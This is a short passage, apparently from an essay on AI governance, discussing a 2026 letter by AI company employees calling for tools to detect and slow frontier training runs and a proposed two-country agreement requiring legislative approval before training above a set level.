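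A public refusal would have no effect if developers could ignore it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Inspectors would need a way to detect large training runs in any country, and governments would need to agree on how to respond when inspectors found one. The major AI powers might also reject the arrangement.

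The two countries could start with a more limited agreement that neither will train a system above a specified level until both have examined the evidence and their legislatures have voted. This would protect people in other countries without obtaining their consent, and those countries could reasonably demand to join before the first approval. Opinion polls would be useful in the meantime because they can reveal a lack of strong support, although a favourable result cannot authorise the risk.
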